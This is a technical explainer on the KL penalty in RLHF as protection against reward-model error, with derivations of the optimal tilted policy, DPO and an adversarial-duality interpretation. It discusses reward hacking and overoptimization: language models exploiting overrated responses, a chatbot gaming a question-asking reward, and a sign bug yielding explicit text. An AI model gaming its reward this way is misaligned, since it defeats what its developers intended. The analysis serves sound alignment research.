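# The KL penalty in RLHF as protection against reward-model error

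## Reward models, their errors and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. Human labelers compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. The scores are estimates, and some are wrong, so developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the learned scores.

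### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole response. Developers usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on human-written examples of the task. The resulting supervised model is the reference policy, π_ref.

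Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this pipeline in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the supervised model and the policy being trained, and hired labelers to pick the better summary in each pair. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a post and a summary. They then used that number as the reward in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

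A comparison is not a number, so fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, under which the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labelers' choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers choose the best of four responses and used the corresponding formula with four terms in the denominator.

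Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states in a lemma that the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) imply the same preferences for any function f of the prompt. A second lemma shows that they also lead to the same optimal policy, because f(x) changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant per prompt, and developers choose an overall level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

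The fitted score r̂ is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure, r*, is the true reward. The reward-model error is Δ(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y), which is positive where the reward model overrates a response. As just argued, an error that is equal for all responses to a prompt does no harm, so only differences in Δ between responses to the same prompt matter.

### Where the scores go wrong

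Some errors begin with the labels. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained models mostly copied sentences from the source text. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred these extracts to the human-written summaries 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which were not quite what the researchers wanted. Other errors arise in fitting the reward model to the labels. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the largest policy-sized reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

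Errors like these can affect ordinary responses, but another source of error grows with distance from the training data. The loss function constrains the reward model's scores on the responses that labelers compared, and on responses similar enough for the network to generalise well. Elsewhere the score is an extrapolation with no comparison to correct it, and Δ can be large in either direction. Policy optimisation makes the positive errors matter more than the negative ones because it raises the probability of responses with high r̂. Since r̂ = r* + Δ, a response can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated. Ziegler and colleagues described the problem as distributional shift, in which a reward model trained on samples from the starting model has to score samples from a policy that has moved away from it. They addressed this directly by continuing to collect labels on new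 samples and retraining the reward model as the policy changed. This helped with summarization but made little difference on simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, an extreme form of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it). If the proxy reward rises by three points and the true reward by one, the average error has grown, but this is not overoptimization because the true reward still rose. Stiennon and colleagues saw overoptimization with human judges when light optimisation improved the summaries but heavy optimisation made the reward model's scores anti-correlated with human preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which later measured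 the effect in a controlled setting, classes it as specification gaming, also known as reward hacking.

### KL divergence and its direction

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to a response, averaged over the trained policy's responses. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

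Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for A and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for B, and their average under the trained policy is 0.51 nats. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages the opposite log-ratios under the reference policy and is 0.37 nats. The order of the arguments matters more at the extremes. If the trained policy never produces B, the divergence is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats in the direction RLHF uses, but infinite in the other. If the reference probability of B were 0.001 and training raised it to one half, the divergence RLHF uses would be 2.76 nats, and if the reference probability were zero, any use of B would make it infinite. The penalty in RLHF therefore rises much more when the policy produces responses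 that the reference policy almost never produces than when it drops responses.

This direction is also convenient to compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the sum over all responses becomes an expectation under the policy that generates them. A developer can therefore estimate it from responses already generated during training, by taking the difference between each response's log-probabilities under the two models.

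Those log-probabilities are sums over tokens. Write h_t for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t | h_t), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t)].

Next take the expectation over responses from π. For any fixed h_t, the expected value of the term at position t is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Hence

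KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ) ].

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the trained policy. The divergence at each token is never negative, although an individual token's log-ratio can be, as A's was above. Small divergences therefore add up, and an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

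### The penalised objective

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with prompts drawn from a dataset, responses drawn from π, and the divergence averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient β sets how many points of reward a nat of divergence costs. An equivalent form, which both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used, gives each response the modified reward r̂(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Implementations usually spread the penalty along the response. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for instance, the reward model's score arrives at the last token while every token carries its own log-ratio term.

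In the two-response example, if B scores one point higher than A, moving from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 raises the expected proxy reward by 0.4 and adds 0.51 nats of divergence. The move therefore increases the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.78. The calculation is the same if B is no better than A and the whole one-point difference is reward-model error. The KL penalty for the move depends on the two policies' probabilities, not on Δ.

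### Where the penalty came from

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that studies agents rewarded for their actions but penalised for deviating from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought it to the fine-tuning of sequence models. It trained a recurrent neural network on melodies, then rewarded the network for obeying rules of music theory and penalised it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers when they added the penalty to a language model trained on human comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues kept it.

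Protection against a faulty reward model was only one of several reasons these researchers had for the penalty. The most visible was fluency. In the 2019 chatbot work, the model without a penalty exploited a reward for asking questions by asking one at every turn, running to the maximum length and writing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The models with the penalty wrote plausible, polite sentences, and human raters scored them significantly higher as a group. Ziegler and colleagues treated fluency as part of the task. Their labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the KL term was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they dropped it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks. The reward in that test was a fixed sentiment classifier, which the researchers had chosen as the target, so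 the gibberish did not come from a poor estimate of the target. It appeared because the reward did not include fluency, which the penalty had been preserving.

A bug in the same project showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without correcting a reward that is wrong everywhere. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

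Diversity was another reason. The negative of the divergence splits into two parts,

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log π_ref(y|x)] + H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The first part favours text that is likely under the reference policy. The entropy part discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses, which Jaques and colleagues noted as a known failure of dialogue systems. Stiennon and colleagues likewise described the KL term as an entropy bonus that deters collapse to a single mode.

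The remaining reason for the penalty is reward error itself. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues said that it keeps outputs from differing too much from those in the reward model's training data. In the chatbot work, the researchers worried that value estimates are noisy where data are sparse, and that maximising over noisy estimates favours overestimates. They also took the lowest of several randomised estimates to counter this, so they did not rely on the KL term alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's instruction-following model InstructGPT, gave the penalty's purpose as "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

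This argument has a gap, because the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, while the reward model's reliability depends on which responses labelers compared. The two match when all the compared responses come from the reference policy, as in the simplest setup of Ziegler and colleagues, but Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs from a mixture of sources. The reward model may also overrate a response that the reference policy often produces, as the bias toward long summaries shows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards. Yet the penalty must give some protection, because it limits how far a policy can shift toward an overrated response. The remaining question is exactly what protection it gives, and against which errors.

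## The optimal policy: the reference model reweighted by reward

How much protection the penalty gives depends on which policy maximises the penalised objective. That policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This closed form shows how an error in a response's score changes the probability that the trained policy produces that response.

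### Deriving the optimum

The penalised objective is an average over prompts. If a policy may use any distribution for each prompt, each prompt's term has its own maximum, so fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since r̂(y) equals β log exp(r̂(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)) ].

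This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. Its sum is instead

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β),

known as the partition function. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted reference policy:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

Now write the denominator as Z·π_β(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, because the probabilities π(y) sum to one, and

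J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

Z depends on the reference policy, the scores and β, but not on π. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the only maximiser. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives this derivation in an appendix and credits the result to earlier work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole trajectory, so y can also stand for a sequence of states and actions.

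The last equation also measures how far any other policy falls short. A policy π misses the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π_β).

### The optimal value and the limits of β

At the optimum, the divergence is zero and the objective equals β log Z. Because Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses, β log Z lies between the reference policy's mean score and the highest score of any response it can produce.

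As β goes to infinity, exp(r̂/β) approaches one for every response, so the tilted policy approaches the reference policy and β log Z approaches the mean score. For large finite β, a Taylor expansion shows that the mean proxy reward rises by about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of r̂ under the reference policy.

As β goes to zero, any difference in score outweighs any fixed difference in reference probability. The tilted policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it among tied responses in proportion to their reference probabilities, and β log Z approaches the top score. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero for every β, but this excludes little in practice because a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability. In the limit, the policy would produce whichever string the reward model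 scores highest, however implausible the text.

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A probability 0.70, B 0.29 and C 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by six points.

At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.70 for A, 0.29·e = 0.788 for B and 0.01·e³ = 0.201 for C. They sum to Z = 1.689, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

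| β | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 0.501 | 0.281 | 0.049 | 0.403 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.823 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.071 | −1.448 | 2.215 | 0.964 |

The mean proxy reward rises at every step down the table. The true reward rises slightly at first, because the policy shifts probability from A to B, where the scores are right. The true reward peaks at about 0.286 near β = 2.7, and once β drops below about 1.5, the policy is worse than the reference policy. Moving from β = 2 to β = 1 is overoptimization in the sense defined earlier.

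C starts with one seventieth of A's probability, so it needs a lead in proxy reward of β ln 70, or about 4.25β, to become as probable as A. Its lead is 3, so it becomes more probable than A when β falls below 0.71, and more probable than B when β falls below 0.59.

The weighting is exponential because of the direction of the divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also gives the optimum for the opposite direction, with a penalty of β KL(π_ref‖π). That optimum is π_ref(y)·β/(c − r̂(y)), where the constant c exceeds the highest score and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 1, this policy gives C a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.12. C has a weight of only 0.01 in the reversed penalty, so producing it more often has little direct effect on the penalty.

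### How an error enters the policy

For any two responses, the normalising constant cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/β).

If the reward model errs by Δ on a single response, the error multiplies that response's weight by exp(Δ/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. The odds of sampling that response rather than any other therefore change by the same factor.

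With its correct score of −3, C would have a probability of about 1 in 3,000 at β = 1. The six-point error multiplies its odds by e⁶, or about 403, which raises the probability to 0.119. The factor is about 20 at β = 2 and about 163,000 at β = 0.5. If the scores were right, the mean true reward would rise as the penalty weakened, from 0.40 at β = 2 to 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.75 at β = 0.5.

A general bound is possible when every error is at most ε in size. Let J\* be the penalised objective with the true reward r\* in place of r̂, and let π\*_β be its optimum. For any one policy, J and J\* differ by the policy's expected error, which is at most ε. Switching from J\* to J therefore lowers the value of π\*_β by at most ε. Under J, the policy π_β does at least as well as π\*_β, and switching back to J\* costs π_β at most another ε. Hence

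J\*(π\*_β) − J\*(π_β) ≤ 2ε.

This bound does not involve β, but a second one does. By the identity derived above, the loss equals β KL(π_β‖π\*_β), and π_β is just π\*_β reweighted by exp(Δ/β). Introduce the error gradually, with weights exp(sΔ) and s rising from 0 to 1/β. The divergence from π\*_β then grows at the rate s·Var_s(Δ), where Var_s(Δ) is the variance of the error under the policy at that stage. A quantity confined between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², so the total divergence is at most ε²/(2β²), and

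J\*(π\*_β) − J\*(π_β) ≤ ε²/(2β).

The second bound is smaller whenever ε is below 4β. With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, it limits the loss to 0.125, while the first allows a loss of 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* studies the same gap and cites earlier work that bounds it by a quantity proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The quadratic bound fits that rate, since estimation errors commonly shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their squares shrink in proportion to 1/n.

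Both bounds require the reward model to be accurate to within ε on every response, including those that labelers never saw. In the example the errors are 0, 0 and 6. Subtracting 3 from each leaves the optimal policy unchanged and gives ε = 3, so at β = 1 the bounds are 6 and 4.5. The actual loss is 0.59. The bounds are loose because they don't depend on how rarely the reference policy produces the overrated response.

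### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence, then normalises. The tilted reference policy has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r̂/β) as the likelihood and the tilted policy as the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the likelihood by introducing an event O, roughly that a text meets the standard set by the reward. In their appendix, where β = 1, a text with reward r satisfies O with probability exp(r). A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing the optimal policy. In the three-response example, subtracting 3 from every score makes the probabilities of O 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B and 1 for C.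 Conditioning the reference policy on O then gives 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119, as before. Their own example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

On this account, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is variational inference, which adjusts a tractable distribution to match a posterior as closely as possible. At β = 1, the penalised objective is a lower bound on log P(O), and the gap between them is KL(π‖π_β). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update from the prior.

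Korbak and colleagues proposed this reading to explain why fine-tuned models need the penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the top-scoring text, which nobody would want from a model. They stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so their case for the penalty does not depend on reward-model error. They also point to generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence from a target distribution in the opposite direction. It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but obtains comparable results. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

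The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and reward-model error is a fault in the target. Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior for a given likelihood, even if that likelihood is wrong. In the example, 0.119 is the correct posterior probability of C given a likelihood for C that is 403 times too high relative to the others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that language models can exploit a reward model's flaws. They add that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on hyperparameters, which include β.

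The reading does imply some resistance to error when the reference policy is a good prior. If the reference policy rarely produces bad responses, a bad response becomes common only if the reward model mistakenly gives it a high score. An excellent response that is just as rare needs an equally high score to become common.

The word "Bayesian" might also suggest that the policy avoids responses whose scores are uncertain, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the opposite follows. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards and average the likelihood over it. The result is the usual optimum with an effective reward of

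β log E[exp(r/β)].

Because the exponential function is convex, this score is never less than the average reward. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the score equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises it.

Suppose C's reward is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The average is 0, but at β = 1 the effective reward is about 2.31. The policy then produces C with probability 0.063, compared with 0.007 if it used the average reward. This happens because the possible reward of 3 raises the average likelihood more than the possible reward of −3 lowers it. To make uncertainty lower the score, Hahami and colleagues need a separate worst-case step, in which an adversary chooses the reward distribution.

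Korbak and colleagues say the reading also fails to explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. The large-β approximations above give such a relation, since a gain of V/β and a divergence of V/(2β²) make the gain equal to √(2V·KL). But these approximations hold only for small departures from the reference policy, whereas the pattern appeared throughout training.

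### Reversing the formula: direct preference optimization

The closed form converts a reward into a policy, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses it in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = β log [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.524 for A, 0.476 for B and 2.476 for C. Adding log Z = 0.524 to each recovers the scores 0, 1 and 3.

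*Direct Preference Optimization* substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt enters that model, so β log Z(x) cancels. The cancellation makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and is expensive even to estimate. For a policy π_θ with parameters θ, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

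−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

A developer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without training a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. The implicit reward is β log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger step when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent, because as long as π_ref gives every response positive probability, each family of rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt contains exactly one reward of this form.

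The β in the DPO loss is the same KL coefficient. If labelers' choices imply that one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the first response over the second by exp(1/β). "Direct Preference Optimization" uses β = 0.5 for summarization, which gives a factor of 7.4, and 0.1 by default, which gives about 22,000.

DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from the same imperfect comparisons. An error of Δ in the implicit reward changes the odds by a factor of exp(Δ/β). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) lists DPO and classical RLHF among the methods that suffer from overoptimization.

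DPO also applies the penalty less directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss's use of the reference model, and the loss never computes the divergence. Suppose the comparisons in the example cover only A and B. The loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same whether C has a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. An explicit KL penalty would penalise the second policy far more. In DPO, C's probability depends on how the network generalises from the compared responses.

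### How closely training approaches the optimum

The derivation allows any distribution over responses, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may not be one of these. Training must also sample high-scoring responses before it can reinforce them. In the example, a set of 100 samples from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no C. At β = 0.5, the estimate of Z from such a set would be near 2.9, while the true value is 6.9. PPO faces a similar difficulty because it learns from the current policy's responses. It also limits how far each update can move the policy.

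*Direct Preference Optimization* shows experimentally that the choice of algorithm matters even when the objective is the same. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They did 22 training runs across several methods and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so PPO must have fallen short of it. The comparison covers one simple task and a small model.

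When the proxy reward is wrong, a policy that falls short of the optimum can earn more true reward. Suppose training at β = 1 never finds C and settles on the best mixture of A and B, with probabilities of 0.470 and 0.530. The penalised objective is then 0.398, only 0.127 below its maximum, but the mean true reward is 0.530, compared with 0.110 for the optimal policy. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. When a policy trained with a KL penalty performs well, incomplete optimisation may therefore be part of the reason.

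## The penalty as a game against an adversary who changes the reward

The KL penalty also has a worst-case interpretation. Suppose an adversary can change the scores of responses, within limits, to lower a given policy's expected reward as much as possible. Under one particular set of limits, the largest possible drop is exactly β KL(π‖π_ref). Maximising the penalised objective is then the same as maximising expected reward against that adversary. In this worst-case sense, the penalty guards against a specific set of reward-model errors, namely the changes those limits allow.

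### The duality for a single prompt

As in the derivation of the optimal policy, we consider a single prompt. The adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the score of each response y. The perturbed reward is r̂(y) − Δ(y), so a positive Δ lowers a response's reward and a negative Δ raises it. We use the same symbol for reward-model error because, if the reward model overrates each response by Δ(y), the perturbed reward is the true reward.

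The adversary faces a single constraint,

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The perturbations that satisfy it form the perturbation set. The result to prove is

β KL(π‖π_ref) = max E_π[Δ], over all Δ in the perturbation set.

The proof tilts the reference policy by Δ instead of by the score. Let W = E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] and let q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β)/W, which is a proper distribution. Writing out the divergence of π from q gives

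β KL(π‖q) = β KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[Δ] + β log W.

The left side cannot be negative, so

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

Inside the perturbation set the last term is zero or negative, and no permitted Δ can take more than β KL(π‖π_ref) from the policy. One perturbation takes exactly that much:

Δ_π(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Its average under π is β KL(π‖π_ref) by definition. It also meets the constraint exactly, because E_ref[π/π_ref] is the sum of the probabilities π(y), which is one. The equality is a case of convex duality, because the KL divergence and the logarithm of an exponential average are conjugate functions.

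Subtracting both sides from the expected proxy reward and maximising over policies gives

max_π { E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) } = max_π min_Δ E_π[r̂ − Δ],

with Δ restricted to the perturbation set. The policy moves first and the adversary replies. The set is the same for every policy, although the adversary's best choice within it depends on the policy.

The constraint requires the sum of π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) over all responses to be at most 1, where Δ(y) is the cut in response y's reward. For a given cut, a response adds more to the sum if the reference policy produces it more often, and the amount it adds grows exponentially with the size of the cut. In the three-response example at β = 1, lowering C's reward by 3 points makes its term 0.01·e³, or 0.20. Lowering A's reward by 3 points would make its term 14.1, which the constraint forbids. Even if the adversary raised the rewards of all other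 responses without limit, it could not lower the reward of y by more than β log[1/π_ref(y)]. At β = 1, this maximum cut is 0.36 for A, 1.24 for B and 4.61 for C.

The same reasoning applies to tokens. Suppose the adversary perturbs the reward at each token and must meet the constraint separately after every prefix. Averaging over the last token first, then the one before it, and so on, shows that the total perturbation meets the constraint for the whole response. The worst case Δ_π is the sum of the terms β log[π(y_t|h_t)/π_ref(y_t|h_t)], each of which meets the constraint at its position with equality. Having to balance cuts and raises at every token therefore doesn't weaken the adversary. These terms are also the per-token penalties that RLHF implementations subtract from the reward.

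### The adversary's best reply and indifference

For the optimal policy at β = 1, the worst-case perturbations are the log-ratios from the discussion of DPO:

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Proxy reward | Worst-case Δ | Perturbed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.414 | 0 | −0.524 | 0.524 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.119 | 3 | 2.476 | 0.524 |

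The adversary lowers the rewards of B and C, which training made more likely, and raises that of A. All three perturbed rewards equal 0.524, which is β log Z, the optimal value of the penalised objective. This holds in general, because the closed form for the optimal policy gives r̂(y) − β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log Z for every response.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, identified this levelling as the indifference property of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy leaves the other with no reason to prefer one option to another. If the perturbed rewards differed, the policy could gain by moving probability to the response with the highest one. For example, if the policy matches the reference policy, the adversary's best reply is to leave the rewards at 0, 1 and 3, so the policy would gain by producing C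 more often.

The value is the same if the adversary moves first. The policy then picks the response with the highest perturbed reward, so the adversary minimizes that maximum. It does this by making every perturbed reward equal to a constant c, with Δ = r̂ − c. The lowest c that the constraint allows satisfies E_ref[exp((r̂ − c)/β)] = 1, which again gives c = β log Z.

The game also explains why the best policy randomises. If the policy always produced C, the adversary could raise the rewards of A and B enormously without benefiting the policy. It could then use nearly its whole budget to lower the reward of C, leaving the policy with about 3 − 4.61 = −1.61. Always producing A guarantees −0.36, and always producing B guarantees −0.24. The reference policy guarantees 0.320 and the optimal mixture 0.524. Ortega and Lee reach the same conclusion from an example in which spreading probability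 over many options protects the agent.

The worst-case perturbation of C is 2.476 because its score of 3 is that far above 0.524. The actual error in the score is 6, but the perturbation would be the same if the score were accurate. The adversary's choice depends only on the two policies and β, so it is not an estimate of where the reward model is wrong.

### How the result developed

The adversarial interpretation predates RLHF for language models. Ortega and Lee proved the result for a single decision while studying agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option. Instead of giving the adversary a budget, they penalized it in proportion to the average of an exponential under the reference policy. They write the KL penalty coefficient as 1/β, so their exp(βΔ) is exp(Δ/β) here. In this notation, their adversary's optimal reward reductions are Δ_π plus the constant β log β, which doesn't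 affect the policy's choice.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to multi-step decisions and to any convex penalty. They also proved that the policy that maximises the penalised objective is optimal for the worst-case reward when no penalty is applied. For a single prompt, the second result is weaker than it may sound. In the example, the worst-case reward is 0.524 for every response, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always produces C.

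Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, explicitly described the set of rewards the adversary can choose from when training uses an entropy bonus and no reference policy. They mention that the result may help when rewards are learned or misspecified. They evaluated trained policies on four simulated control tasks under the worst reward in the set, and the entropy-regularised policies did well while those from standard reinforcement learning did not. The worst reward is r − log π, so its average is the expected reward plus the entropy, which the entropy-regularised policies were trained to maximise. The experiment confirms the theorem but gives no evidence that real reward errors resemble the set.

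Omitting the reference policy changes the guarantee even when the optimal policy stays the same. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, two actions have rewards 2 and 1. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The worst-case reward r − log π is 2.31 for both actions, so the supposed adversary has raised both rewards. With a KL penalty to a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are the same because the two objectives differ only by the constant log 2. But the worst-case reward is now 1.62 for both actions, so the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62.

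Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) made this correction in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They observed that a policy with an entropy bonus is robust only to increases in reward, which is of little use. They derived the perturbation set for the KL penalty, including the reference policy, and for a wider family of divergences. They wrote the penalty coefficient as 1/β, so replacing 1/β with β turns their constraint into the one above. They also brought together the earlier results and named learning from human preferences as an application. Their sequential experiment, however, used a grid world, in which the adversary made moves toward the goal less rewarding and moves toward water more rewarding until the agent was indifferent between them.

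In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction, starting from a chosen set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against it. The penalty is the set's support function, which is the largest expected loss that any reward in the set can cause the policy. They also cover uncertainty about how an environment responds to actions, but this matters little here because adding a token to a text has a known result.

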